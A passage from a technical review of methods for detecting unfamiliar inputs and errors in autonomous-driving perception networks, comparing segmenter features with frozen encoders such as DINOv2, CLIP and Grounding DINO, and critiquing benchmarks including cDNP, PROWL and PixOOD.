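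The result was different on corrupted images. With the heaviest random noise, the detector erred on 82 percent of images, and the monitor on its features caught fewer than 6 percent of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the model is sensitive to whatever disturbs the model. The method may also have little to examine when the detector misses the runway, because it takes its features from detected boxes. The input-only monitor caught every error under heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. In the heaviest fog it rejected 95 percent of images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. Overall, the results support using the model's own features on ordinary inputs but count against it on badly degraded ones. They are weak evidence about DINOv2, whose embeddings hold far more information than the input-only monitor's four image statistics.

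Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) provide a more direct test on roads in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the internal features of two driving networks and checked whether the resulting novelty scores predicted errors. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car, and they counted an error when its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The best novelty score predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.73. VAD plans the car's path, and they counted an error when its plan strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path or introduced a collision. Novelty scores barely predicted these errors, with an AUROC of 0.50 for VAD's image features and 0.53 for its overhead view of the scene.

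Advani and colleagues did much better with small classifiers trained on examples of past errors. Classifiers given internal features reached 0.78 for LaneSegNet and 0.84 for VAD. Yet one given only LaneSegNet's finished map reached 0.825, and one given VAD's planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion reached 0.90. Adding the internal features to either classifier's inputs gave no measurable improvement. In image classification, Averly and Chao similarly found that the network's highest class probability, the simplest score they tried, was generally the best at picking out misclassified images of familiar classes.

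These results weaken the case for using internal features more than they weaken the case for a model-specific monitor, because a finished map reflects LaneSegNet's particular mistakes as much as the network's internal features do. But if the map alone predicts the errors, the carmaker can monitor the network without the supplier giving access to its internals.

The perception model's own features look better in results for object detectors. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a detector had missed any object in a frame. The network takes features from four depths of the detector and learns how much weight to give each. In all four combinations of two driving datasets and two detectors, its AUROC, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, was higher than that of a monitor using only the detector's confidence scores. The margin was under one percentage point in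 one case and over ten in another. Features from the last layer alone did worse than the confidence scores on one of the two datasets, so the choice of depth matters. *LFA* does not include a frozen encoder in its comparison, although Keser had earlier led the benchmark of frozen encoders for whole frames.

Both *LFA* and the stronger monitors of Advani and colleagues need labelled errors, which plain novelty scoring does not. *ReAP* (2026), a study of robot arms, suggests why the labels help. Neither frozen DINOv2 features nor the control network's own features clearly separated failed attempts from successful ones. The DINOv2 features grouped the images mainly by task, while a representation trained on examples of failure grouped failures from different tasks together. Distance in either of the first two feature spaces would mostly have measured how unusual the task looked.

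### cDNP

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022, revised 2023) has the best result for plain novelty scoring in a segmenter's own features. Its method, combined Deep Neighbor Proximity (cDNP), looks for unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. Any segmenter necessarily mislabels such objects, so detecting them is also a test of error detection, though it leaves out errors on familiar classes.

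The method uses a segmenter trained in the usual way and leaves it unchanged. The engineer passes the training images through the segmenter and collects feature vectors from one of its internal layers. The Cityscapes training set would yield about 24 million vectors at one per 16-by-16-pixel square. Galesso and colleagues keep 100,000, choosing them class by class to cover the variety within each class.

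For a new frame, the method takes the feature vector $t$ at each position and finds the three closest reference vectors, $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(3)}$. The distance score is the mean of the three distances:

$$s = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert t - r_{(i)} \rVert_2 .$$

The second ingredient comes from the segmenter's output. Before a segmenter assigns a class to a pixel, it computes a raw score, or logit, $\ell_c$ for each class $c$. The logit score combines them as

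$$e = -\log \sum_c \exp(\ell_c) ,$$

which is high when no class has a large logit. The distance map is coarser than the image, so the method enlarges it to full size. It then divides the distances by the largest one found on the training images, rescales the logit score so that its training values run from 0 to 1, and adds the two. A value above 1 on either part means that the pixel is stranger by that measure than anything in the training set.

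Adding the logit and distance scores makes sense because they produce different false alarms. The logit score tends to be high along class borders and on distant objects, where the segmenter gives similar scores to several familiar labels. The distance score is less prone to these false alarms. Neither score needs example anomalies.

Galesso and colleagues ran the method with four encoders. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. MiT and ViT are transformers, in which each position can use information from all the others. The table lists the AP of each score, in percent, on RoadAnomaly and on StreetHazards, a synthetic driving dataset with 250 kinds of unfamiliar object and its own training set.

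| Encoder | RoadAnomaly: logit | RoadAnomaly: distance | RoadAnomaly: sum | StreetHazards: logit | StreetHazards: distance | StreetHazards: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.0 | 40.9 | 46.7 | 15.8 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| MiT-B2 | 69.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 16.1 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| ViT-S | 56.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 18.2 | 45.7 | 43.9 |

With ResNet-50, neighbour distance does slightly worse than the logit score on RoadAnomaly and much worse on StreetHazards. With ViT-S, the encoder in the Segmenter model, it beats the logit score by 23 points on RoadAnomaly and 28 on StreetHazards. Adding the two scores works better than using either alone, except with ViT-S on StreetHazards, where neighbour distance alone is better.

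A larger version, with the ViT-B encoder, reached an AP of 88.9 on RoadAnomaly21, the highest in Galesso and colleagues' comparison. They had chosen which internal features to use partly by performance on RoadAnomaly, so it is reassuring that the method also did well on RoadAnomaly21, whose organisers keep most of the labels hidden. The method did worse on the small obstacles in RoadObstacle21, scoring 72.7, while a detector trained on synthetic anomalies scored 85.6. Galesso and colleagues blame the coarse grid of features.

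### What the architecture changes

The two convolutional segmenters were more accurate than the two smaller transformers, but their features were worse for monitoring. On Cityscapes, they scored 78 and 81 on the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, against about 72 for the transformers. A carmaker that chose its segmenter on accuracy alone would have chosen ConvNeXt, whose features made a poor monitor.

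Galesso and colleagues trace part of the difference to the way transformers divide their features. A transformer layer has several heads, and each head computes its own part of the feature vector and can attend to different parts of the image. When they retrained ViT-S with one head instead of six, the AP of the distance score fell from 80 to 45. Splitting ConvNeXt's last features into three separately computed groups raised its AP from 31 to 44 and lowered segmentation accuracy by only one point. They suggest a link to the fact that distances tend to become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because even the improved ConvNeXt scored far below the six-head ViT-S.

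Where in the network the features come from matters almost as much. In each attention layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch, and compares queries with keys to determine how much each patch takes from the others. With ViT-B, the keys of the last layer gave an AP of 85.4, while the layer's output gave 71.6. With MiT, the queries gave 79.4, while the output gave only 48.6. An engineer who used the final features, as many monitors do, could have concluded that MiT's features were of little use.

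Training time also affects detection, which usually peaked before the segmenter had finished learning and then declined. Galesso and colleagues attribute the decline to growing overconfidence. It fits the view that training on a few classes gradually discards information that a monitor needs. An engineer who relies on the segmenter's own features therefore depends on training decisions that someone else made to improve segmentation.

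Galesso and colleagues also applied the same distance score to frozen encoders trained without labels. On RoadAnomaly, DINO reached an AP of 67.8 and iBOT, a similar encoder, reached 55.3, compared with about 85 for the segmenter's own features in a network of the same type and size. The segmenter's features also raised fewer false alarms than DINO's, flagging 8 percent of ordinary pixels rather than 19 percent at the threshold that catches 95 percent of anomalous ones. Training on 19 street classes apparently made this network's features more useful for finding unfamiliar objects.

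Yet DINO's 67.8 is far above the 27.8 and 40.9 that the two convolutional segmenters achieved with their own features. On this test, adding a frozen encoder would have improved results for someone with a ResNet-50 segmenter but worsened them for someone with a ViT segmenter. The comparison used the original DINO, not DINOv2, which appeared in 2023 with street scenes in its training set.

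## How well frozen encoders separate unusual frames

The main evidence on whole frames is the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, who describe it as the first systematic test of these encoders on driving scenes. They tested 19 networks (eight versions of CLIP, five of DINO, four of DINOv2 and two of Grounding DINO) with five scoring rules each. In most tests, they used the Cityscapes training images as the reference set and the Cityscapes validation images as the familiar test frames, and counted every frame from another dataset as unfamiliar.

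The tests on new kinds of object used Lost and Found and Bravo-Synobj, a set of Cityscapes photographs with objects added by a generative model. The tests on changed appearance used Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, lens flare or raindrops on the lens, and ACDC images, in which the weather is real. The Indian Driving Dataset and RoadObstacle21 contain both new kinds of object and changed appearance.

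Keser and colleagues used one segmenter as the perception model, a DeepLabV3+ network with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained on Cityscapes. They ran seven existing detection methods on it. They also applied their own scoring rules to networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, and to autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. They trained the autoencoders on Cityscapes.

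Keser and colleagues chose to judge whole frames partly because pixel-level detectors raise many false alarms. They also argue that a shift in one part of a frame makes further, undetected shifts elsewhere very likely, so the vehicle should treat the whole frame as unreliable. This argument is reasonable for fog but less convincing for a tyre on an otherwise ordinary road.

### The five scoring rules

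Two of the rules use cosine similarity. One averages a frame's similarity to all reference images, and the other takes its similarity to their mean. The two should rank frames almost identically, and they do on nearly every dataset. On Lost and Found their AUROCs differ by up to 0.08, but another table in the supplement gives equal values for some of the same encoders, so the difference may be a processing error.

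The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the reference set. A function $\phi$ maps each embedding $f$ into a space with more dimensions. There the method looks for a flat boundary that separates the reference embeddings from the origin by as wide a margin as possible, while allowing a small share of them to fall on the wrong side. The familiarity score is

$$c(f) = w \cdot \phi(f) - \rho ,$$

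where $w$ sets the direction of the boundary and $\rho$ its offset. In the original space, this flat boundary can become a closed surface around the familiar embeddings. Keser and colleagues chose the type of function by looking for the highest average score on the reference images. This is a questionable criterion, because the size of the score depends on the function as well as on the quality of the fit.

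The Gaussian mixture needs even more data than the Mahalanobis distance, because each Gaussian has its own covariance matrix and gets only a share of the reference images. If the mixture divided the Cityscapes training images among three Gaussians, each would get fewer than 1,000 on average, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for embeddings of 1,024 numbers without regularisation. With embeddings from the largest DINOv2 network, the same problem would arise with only two Gaussians.

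The normalizing flow is a design called Real-NVP. Each layer splits the embedding into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$, keeps $x_1$ as it is, and transforms $x_2$ using two small networks, $s$ and $t$:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp(s(x_1)) + t(x_1) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Since $x_1$ passes through unchanged, anyone who has the output can recompute $s(x_1)$ and $t(x_1)$ and undo the step. The logarithm of the factor by which the layer stretches space is simply the sum of the entries of $s(x_1)$. Keser and colleagues tried stacks of two, four and six such steps.

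None of the five is a nearest-neighbour score. That omission turns out to matter when comparing the frozen encoders with the segmenter.

### Obstacles and new objects

The table gives the AUROC values that Keser and colleagues report for selected combinations in the conference version of the paper. The fog is synthetic, and is the denser of two levels.

| Features | Score | Lost and Found | Painted-in objects | Dense fog | Synthetic rain |
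|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter, ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Segmenter, ResNet-50 | GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Flow | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Flow | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet Swin-B | Flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
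| Grounding DINO Swin-B | Flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Lost and Found, the nearest-neighbour score on the segmenter's own features reaches 0.68. A mixture on the frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 reaches 0.76, the same mixture on CLIP's ResNet-50 reaches 0.90, and a flow on Grounding DINO reaches 0.95. The gap looks larger in FPR95, which here is the share of unfamiliar frames missed. Grounding DINO with a flow misses 16 percent of the Lost and Found frames, compared with 78 percent for the segmenter's nearest-neighbour score.

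Only the comparison between ImageNet and CLIP comes close to isolating the features, so the apparent steady progress across these four results may partly reflect other differences. Both networks are ResNet-50s (CLIP's is slightly modified) and the scoring rule is the same, so the rise from 0.76 to 0.90 is good evidence that broader pre-training helps to separate these frames. (Two columns appear to be swapped in one table in the supplement, which lists 0.76 under the support vector machine and 0.70 under the mixture, but CLIP leads by a similar margin either way.) However, neither network is the perception model, so this comparison shows only that one frozen encoder is better than another.

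The rise from 0.68 to 0.76 combines a change of network with a change from the nearest-neighbour score to a mixture. Between CLIP and Grounding DINO, the architecture, training and scoring rule all change. With a mixture, Grounding DINO reaches 0.91 and CLIP's ResNet-50 reaches 0.90. Replacing the mixture with the flow accounts for the rest of Grounding DINO's gain, but it lowers the result for CLIP's ResNet-50 to 0.82.

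### The missing comparison

Keser and colleagues do not use the same scoring rule for the segmenter's features and the frozen encoders' features. A fair test would fit a mixture or a flow to the segmenter's features, or use the nearest-neighbour score on a frozen encoder, but they report neither. In the supplement, they fit mixtures and flows only to ImageNet networks and the autoencoders.

Of the networks trained only on driving images, only the autoencoders had a mixture or a flow fitted to their features, and they did badly. None exceeded 0.68 on Lost and Found with either rule. This is weak evidence about how a segmenter would do, because an autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels and can do that fairly well without representing what kind of object they belong to.

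Nearest-neighbour scoring might also have changed the ranking of the frozen encoders. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several frozen encoders on ordinary image-classification tests, where DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score beat all the others by a large margin. In the driving benchmark, DINOv2 is never tested with that score and usually ranks behind CLIP and Grounding DINO. The tests differ in many other ways, so the scoring rule may not be the reason, but it would be easy to check.

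The segmenter's results also probably understate how well its network can separate unusual frames. The energy score, which is the same quantity as the logit score in cDNP, gets an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.50 on all four datasets, no better than guessing. The nearest-neighbour score gets 0.42 on synthetic rain, so it tends to rate rainy frames as more familiar than clear ones. Both methods were designed for networks that give one output per image, but a segmenter gives one per pixel, and Keser and colleagues do not explain how they reduced these to one number per frame. If they averaged over all positions, a few odd pixels on an obstacle would hardly affect the result.

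GradNorm did much better on the same segmenter. For a single prediction with features $h_i$ and probabilities $p_c$ over $C$ classes, its familiarity score is the size of a gradient in the last layer, which works out as

$$\sum_i |h_i| \; \sum_{c} \left| p_c - \frac{1}{C} \right| .$$

The first sum is large when the features are strongly active, and the second is large when the output is very uneven across the classes. On Lost and Found, GradNorm reached 0.80, above the frozen ImageNet ResNet-50. The segmenter therefore contains information about unfamiliar frames that the nearest-neighbour score did not capture.

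The choice of ResNet-50 also limits the comparison. Galesso and colleagues found its features far worse for distance scoring than those of transformer segmenters, so this benchmark doesn't show how a frozen encoder would compare with the features of a good transformer segmenter.

### How the self-supervised encoders did

Grounding DINO, the best encoder overall, scores 0.95 on Lost and Found, and CLIP's largest ResNet scores 0.94 with a mixture. Neither Grounding DINO nor CLIP is self-supervised. The best results for self-supervised encoders on this dataset are 0.91 for DINOv2 and 0.87 for the original DINO.

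Yet an ordinary supervised network comes close to DINOv2. Using similarity to the mean on Lost and Found, Keser and colleagues report in their supplement 0.88 for a ViT-L trained to classify ImageNet photographs and 0.91 for the DINOv2 network of the same size. On synthetic rain, with a flow, the ImageNet network is clearly better: it misses 7 percent of the frames, and DINOv2 misses 37 percent. These results support using a frozen encoder but give little reason to prefer one trained without labels.

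Grounding DINO may also benefit from how Keser and colleagues built its embedding. They joined features from the last three layers of its image encoder, which keeps information from more than one scale. DINOv2's embeddings are the size of a single class token. Earlier layers tend to keep more information about texture and contrast, so the choice of layers could explain part of the difference between the encoders. Testing DINOv2 with several layers joined would help show whether it does.

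Grounding DINO with a flow is also the best of 95 combinations of encoder and scoring rule, as judged by the test results themselves. It leads on so many datasets that luck is an unlikely explanation. But an engineer with another encoder would not know which rule to choose. At night, average similarity on one of CLIP's mid-sized ResNets misses only 7 percent of frames, while a flow on the same embeddings misses 34 percent and a mixture 43 percent. On Lost and Found, the largest DINOv2 does better with average similarity than with a mixture or a flow. A more flexible model of the reference set is not always a better monitor, particularly when it is fitted to fewer than 3,000 images.

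### Fog, rain, night and snow

GradNorm provides the strongest evidence that a vehicle can monitor weather with its perception model, without a separate encoder. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of clear frames, it misses 6 percent of frames in dense synthetic fog and none in synthetic rain. Fog lowers contrast across the whole image, so it plausibly both weakens the features and flattens the class probabilities, and GradNorm multiplies the two effects. On painted-in objects, GradNorm scores 0.45, which is worse than guessing, so the vehicle would still need another method to detect unusual objects.

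Broad pre-training also helps less with weather than with objects. With the same mixture model, the ImageNet ResNet-50 beats CLIP's ResNet-50 on dense fog, 0.92 to 0.85, and on synthetic rain, 0.94 to 0.85. With a flow, CLIP scores 0.94 on fog in the supplement, about the same as the ImageNet network's 0.93. The conference paper makes the gap look larger because it gives CLIP's flow 0.86, which the supplement lists as the support vector machine's score.

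The next table compares larger encoders. Each cell gives the percentage of bad-weather frames missed, first with a mixture and then with a flow. The first three rows use synthetic frames, and the last four use frames from ACDC. For the ACDC rows, the reference images and familiar test frames are clear-weather photographs from the same dataset.

| Condition | CLIP RN50x64 | DINO ViT-B/8 | DINOv2 ViT-S | DINOv2 ViT-L | DINOv2 ViT-G | Grounding DINO Swin-B |
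|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76 / 67 | 72 / 52 | 86 / 83 | 92 / 88 | 89 / 83 | 79 / 36 |
| Dense fog | 26 / 21 | 35 / 9 | 66 / 52 | 84 / 70 | 73 / 54 | 17 / 0 |
| Raindrops on lens | 1 / 4 | 10 / 0 | 16 / 20 | 56 / 37 | 61 / 35 | 0 / 0 |
| Real fog | 6 / 4 | 35 / 35 | 23 / 24 | 69 / 59 | 63 / 46 | 16 / 8 |
| Night | 13 / 23 | 48 / 27 | 63 / 53 | 48 / 39 | 31 / 31 | 10 / 2 |
| Real rain | 26 / 22 | 52 / 58 | 66 / 62 | 83 / 67 | 71 / 58 | 60 / 35 |
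| Snow | 5 / 3 | 38 / 34 | 28 / 15 | 62 / 38 | 49 / 28 | 24 / 4 |

The large DINOv2 networks do badly. In dense synthetic fog, ViT-L misses 84 percent of frames with a mixture and 70 percent with a flow, while Grounding DINO misses 17 percent with a mixture and none with a flow. The gap is smaller but still wide in the real weather of ACDC.

Keser and colleagues say their main tables show the two best versions of each encoder, but for DINOv2 they show only the two largest. The smallest version does much better than both in fog and snow. With a flow, it misses 24 percent of real fog frames, compared with 59 percent for ViT-L and 46 percent for ViT-G. At night the order reverses, and the largest of the four versions does best. The main tables therefore understate how well DINOv2 can detect fog and snow, but even its best version trails CLIP.

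Real rain is hard for nearly every encoder. Grounding DINO detects all the frames with synthetic raindrops on the lens but misses 35 percent of ACDC's rain frames, even with a flow. According to Keser and colleagues, the ACDC images mostly show wet roads and leftover moisture, not falling rain. Drops on the lens distort the picture directly, while a wet road mainly changes reflections and the colour of the asphalt. A test based only on synthetic rain would have greatly overstated what these monitors can do.

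Every combination in the table has some trouble detecting light synthetic fog, but missing it may be harmless. Whether the monitor should flag light fog depends on how well the segmenter handles it, which these numbers do not measure.

### Whether DINOv2 learned to ignore the weather

DINOv2's training may explain its results in fog. The training software crops each photograph differently for the student and the teacher, randomly changes the crops' brightness, contrast and colour, and blurs some of them. The student can match the teacher only if its output stays much the same despite those changes. Fog also lowers contrast, washes out colour and blurs distant things, so it might have little effect on the output of a network trained this way.

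*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea. The study trained linear classifiers on the features of 47 frozen encoders to recover how each image had been processed, such as how strongly it had been compressed or sharpened. On ImageNet, models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, could exceed 80 percent accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing, while self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the image-text models keep so much of this information because their training lacks strong random changes to the images. That fits CLIP's success and DINOv2's failure in fog.

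The original DINO fits this explanation less well. Its training uses the same kind of random changes, yet its ViT-B/8 network with a flow misses only 9 percent of frames in dense synthetic fog. Part of that success comes from its small patches of 8 by 8 pixels. With 16-by-16 patches, DINO's ViT-B misses 34 percent, while the DINOv2 network of the same size, which has 14-by-14 patches, misses 48 percent. The gap is wider with a mixture, where DINO misses 31 percent and DINOv2 misses 66 percent. Random changes in training therefore can't be the whole explanation. The two encoders also differ in their training data and in several parts of the training method, and no experiment in the benchmark separates the effects of these differences.

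The night results also fit the explanation poorly. DINOv2's two largest networks detect night better than they detect real fog or rain, even though training varies image brightness, which should make them overlook darkness. This may be because night is a much bigger change than any made in training, and because it adds new things to the picture, such as headlights and lit windows.

In the bachelor's thesis *An Empirical Analysis of the Embedding Space of the DINOv2 Vision Transformer*, Fröhling (2026) measured the movement of the embeddings more directly. The thesis compares the smallest DINOv2 network's embeddings of ordinary ImageNet photographs with those of artificially damaged ones. Weather effects moved the embeddings less than noise and blur did, but stronger damage of any kind, including weather, moved them further. The blur result also counts against a simple version of the explanation,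 because DINOv2's training already includes random blur, although the artificial blur in the thesis may have been stronger or of a different kind.

DINOv2 embeddings can be used to detect changes in appearance. *Action Forcing* (2026) describes a video generation system that has to detect when its output drifts into another visual style. Human raters labelled 100 generated clips, 20 of which had changed style. The drift in DINOv2's embedding separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.72, better than a CLIP measure and an older texture measure. The detector also flagged clips in which the weather or lighting changed. With only 20 positive examples, the AUROC is imprecise, but the result would be unlikely if DINOv2 discarded all information about weather.

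These findings are compatible if fog does move DINOv2's embeddings, but by less than ordinary streets differ from one another. The video system compares each clip with its own reference, so the scene is nearly constant and a small drift stands out. A novelty monitor compares a foggy street with thousands of other streets. Suppose fog shifts the embedding by 1 along some direction, and clear streets follow a normal distribution along it with a standard deviation of 2. If the score simply measures position along that direction, its AUROC is

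$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.25 instead, the same shift gives an AUROC of almost 1. DINOv2's ViT-L, with a mixture, in fact scored 0.63 on dense fog.

Foggy Cityscapes would allow a direct test, because its images are Cityscapes photographs with fog added. An engineer could embed each photograph with and without fog and compare the shift between the two embeddings with the spread among clear streets. Keser and colleagues did not do this. If the shift were small relative to that spread in every direction, no scoring rule could detect the fog. If it were large in a direction along which clear streets hardly vary, a better density model might detect it.

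For other purposes, insensitivity to weather is an advantage. *Robust Scene Change Detection Using Visual Foundation Models and Cross-Attention Mechanisms* (2024) uses DINOv2 to find what has changed between two visits to the same place, and it relies on features that are robust to differences in light and weather. A monitor meant to detect only new objects would also benefit, since fog would raise fewer alarms. But the same property is a serious weakness in a monitor for a ResNet-50 segmenter that fails in fog.

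### Indian roads and the identity of the dataset

Nearly every encoder appears to do very well on the Indian Driving Dataset. With a flow, the CLIP, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO networks in Keser and colleagues' main comparison miss no Indian frames, and the two DINO networks miss 7 and 26 percent. Results on RoadObstacle21 are about as good. Keser and colleagues say they expected this, because new objects and a new environment together depart further from the training data.

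An FPR95 of zero means that every Indian frame scores as less familiar than 95 percent of the German ones, even a clear, quiet road with only cars on it. A monitor using that threshold would raise an alarm on every frame in India. This could be useful once, as a correct warning that the segmenter is outside the region it was trained for, but it doesn't help decide which Indian frames to distrust. That requires scores that rank Indian frames against each other, and Keser and colleagues' filtering test is the only part of the benchmark that examines such a ranking.

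The monitor might be responding to the camera rather than the road. In another experiment, Ramos and colleagues hid 95 percent of each photograph to remove most of its content, then tried to predict the camera's manufacturer from the embedding. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 percent of the time. All the image-text models exceeded 20 percent, and some exceeded 30. The researchers also checked whether the ten nearest neighbours of each complete photograph came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70 percent for a CLIP network and 54 percent for DINOv2, the latter not far above chance.

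CLIP could therefore separate Indian from German frames partly by which camera took them. This is less likely for DINOv2, which keeps weaker traces of the camera and still misses no Indian frames. It may be responding to the muddy road edges, buildings or vehicles. DINOv2's ViT-L misses most frames in dense fog but none from India, which suggests that it is much more sensitive to a scene's contents and layout than to the weather. These results do not show that the frames are dangerous.

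The same doubt applies, less obviously, to Lost and Found. Its frames come from their own set of streets, and the average obstacle is tiny. An obstacle that small is unlikely to be the main reason one embedding for the whole frame reaches an AUROC of 0.95. The monitor may be partly recognising the places. One control would be to score Lost and Found scenes without obstacles, either by painting the obstacles out or by filming the same streets empty. If the scores stayed high, the monitor would be detecting the dataset rather than the obstacles. Another control would be to score ordinary German streets filmed with a different camera, which a good monitor should accept.

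Bravo-Synobj avoids differences in location because its objects appear in Cityscapes photographs, but it introduces the risk of editing traces that Blum and colleagues noted for pasted objects. Grounding DINO separates the edited frames from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 using average similarity, 0.76 using a mixture, and 0.99 using a flow. The edits must therefore change the embeddings in a way that is small but unlike the normal variation among Cityscapes frames. Either the unfamiliar objects or traces left by the image generator could cause such a change. Passing unaltered frames through the same generator, or having it repaint a patch of road as road, would help distinguish the two causes.

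ACDC gives the most convincing evidence that frozen encoders respond to the shift itself. Its clear and bad-weather images come from the same project and show the same places, so a monitor can't separate them by country or street. CLIP's largest ResNet with a flow still misses only 3 percent of snowy frames and 4 percent of foggy ones, and Grounding DINO misses 2 percent of night frames. But a much simpler monitor might have done nearly as well. Average brightness alone would probably separate most night frames from daytime ones, and the benchmark includes no such baseline.

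## How well frozen encoders separate unusual pixels

Patch scores, unlike an embedding of the whole frame, can show where a tyre lies in the lane. Two patch-based detectors, PROWL and PixOOD, use frozen DINOv2 features and perform well on road benchmarks without training on anomalies. However, PROWL also uses object masks from another network, and PixOOD uses a trained classifier and a hand-picked list of classes, so their results are only partly evidence about DINOv2.

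### PROWL

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues use the smallest DINOv2 network and the 19 Cityscapes classes. For each class, PROWL takes up to 20 labelled objects and averages the patch embeddings inside each object's outline. Each average is called a prototype, and there are at most 380 of them. The prototypes of a class stay separate, so a car seen from behind and a car seen from the side can have different prototypes.

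For a new image, PROWL computes the cosine similarity between every patch and every prototype. The highest similarity, $v$, measures how familiar the patch is. After enlarging the map of similarities to the size of the image, the method reverses and rescales it:

$$w = 1 - \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} .$$

By default, a pixel with $w$ above 0.55 counts as unfamiliar.

If $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the extremes within the image, as the formula implies, this rescaling gives the least familiar pixel a score of 1 in every image, even one of an ordinary street. Suppose the similarities in such a street run from 0.80 to 0.95. PROWL then flags every pixel below about 0.87. If a tyre with a similarity of 0.30 appears, the cut-off drops to about 0.59, and PROWL no longer flags the pixels at 0.80. The score can help to find the strangest part of a frame, but not to determine whether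 the frame contains anything strange. RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contain only images with anomalies, as Genilotti and colleagues point out, so the main tests don't expose this weakness.

The last step uses object masks from CutLER, a network trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. CutLER outlines the foreground objects in an image without naming them. If PROWL has flagged most of the pixels inside an outline, the whole object counts as unfamiliar. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also tried STEGO, which groups DINO features to divide the entire image into regions and needs training on unlabelled images from the domain. The table gives AP and FPR95, in percent, for each version.

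| Dataset | Patches only | With STEGO masks | With CutLER masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 46.0 / 26.6 | 54.0 / 13.5 | 75.3 / 1.8 |
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 61.1 / 20.3 | 45.6 / 26.3 | 70.3 / 8.2 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 11.1 / 47.0 | 40.2 / 14.1 | 73.5 / 5.6 |

### How much of PROWL's result belongs to the features

All three versions use the same DINOv2 features, so the differences between them come from the masks. On RoadAnomaly21, CutLER raises AP by 29 points. On the small objects of RoadObstacle21, the patches alone reach an AP of only 11, and CutLER adds 62 points.

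In a test on railway scenes, CutLER's masks seem to have helped mostly by making up for a short class list. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues gave PROWL six railway classes, with none for vegetation or buildings, and it raised false alarms on both. The flagged pixels overlapped with the true obstacles by only 8 percent (intersection over union). CutLER usually treats trees and distant buildings as background and does not outline them, and with its masks the overlap rose to 83 percent.

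CutLER outlines the objects, so PROWL only has to decide which of them belong to a familiar class. A useful control would flag every object CutLER outlines, without using DINOv2. On a country road with one large animal and no traffic, this might work nearly as well as PROWL, but on a busy street it would flag every car. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues don't report such a control, so it is unclear how much the prototypes add to the masks. STEGO's masks lowered AP on the pasted objects from 61 to 46, so adding masks doesn't always help.

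Part of the fall in FPR95 from 26.6 to 1.8 may arise because the 1.8 was measured at a lower detection rate. A detector that depends on masks can't find an obstacle that has no outline, however low the threshold, so it may never catch 95 percent of anomalous pixels. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues describe their measure as "FPR at the best TPR (or 95%)", where TPR is the share of anomalous pixels detected.

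But the patch-only result probably understates what DINOv2 features can do, because PROWL compares a patch of a wheel, for example, with averages over whole cars. cDNP, which scores a segmenter's own features, keeps individual vectors instead, and even the original DINO did fairly well on RoadAnomaly with cDNP's distance score. Galesso and colleagues also found that cosine similarity did worse than Euclidean distance on a segmenter's features (80.7 AP versus 85.8). A larger encoder seems less promising, since the largest DINOv2 network was only marginally better than the smallest in Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' tests.

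The RoadAnomaly21 figures also appear to come from only ten images. The benchmark's organisers publish labels for the ten validation images but not for the 100 test images, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report results only where labels are public. With so few images, one large animal can make up much of the anomalous area, and outlining it more accurately could raise AP by many points.

The PROWL paper's finding that its method outperforms supervised methods on RoadObstacle21 rests on an even narrower comparison. The paper gives a figure for only one supervised detector, Maskomaly, which reached an AP of 0.96 percent, practically zero, in the PROWL team's own run. Several detectors trained on Cityscapes labels exceed 80 percent on the benchmark's hidden test images.

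### How PixOOD works

For each class, PixOOD, like GROOD, computes a classifier's logit and a distance to familiar examples. Vojíř and colleagues found that GROOD's single mean per class doesn't suit patches, because patches from the same class, such as a car's wheel and its windscreen, can look very different. PixOOD therefore represents each class with up to 1,000 vectors and replaces GROOD's linear layer with a small two-layer network. It uses the ViT-L version of DINOv2, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, and needs the full Cityscapes labels, not just a few objects per class.

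To choose the vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for a class, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} \left( \frac{d(x_i, c_k)}{\beta_k} + \log \beta_k \right)$$

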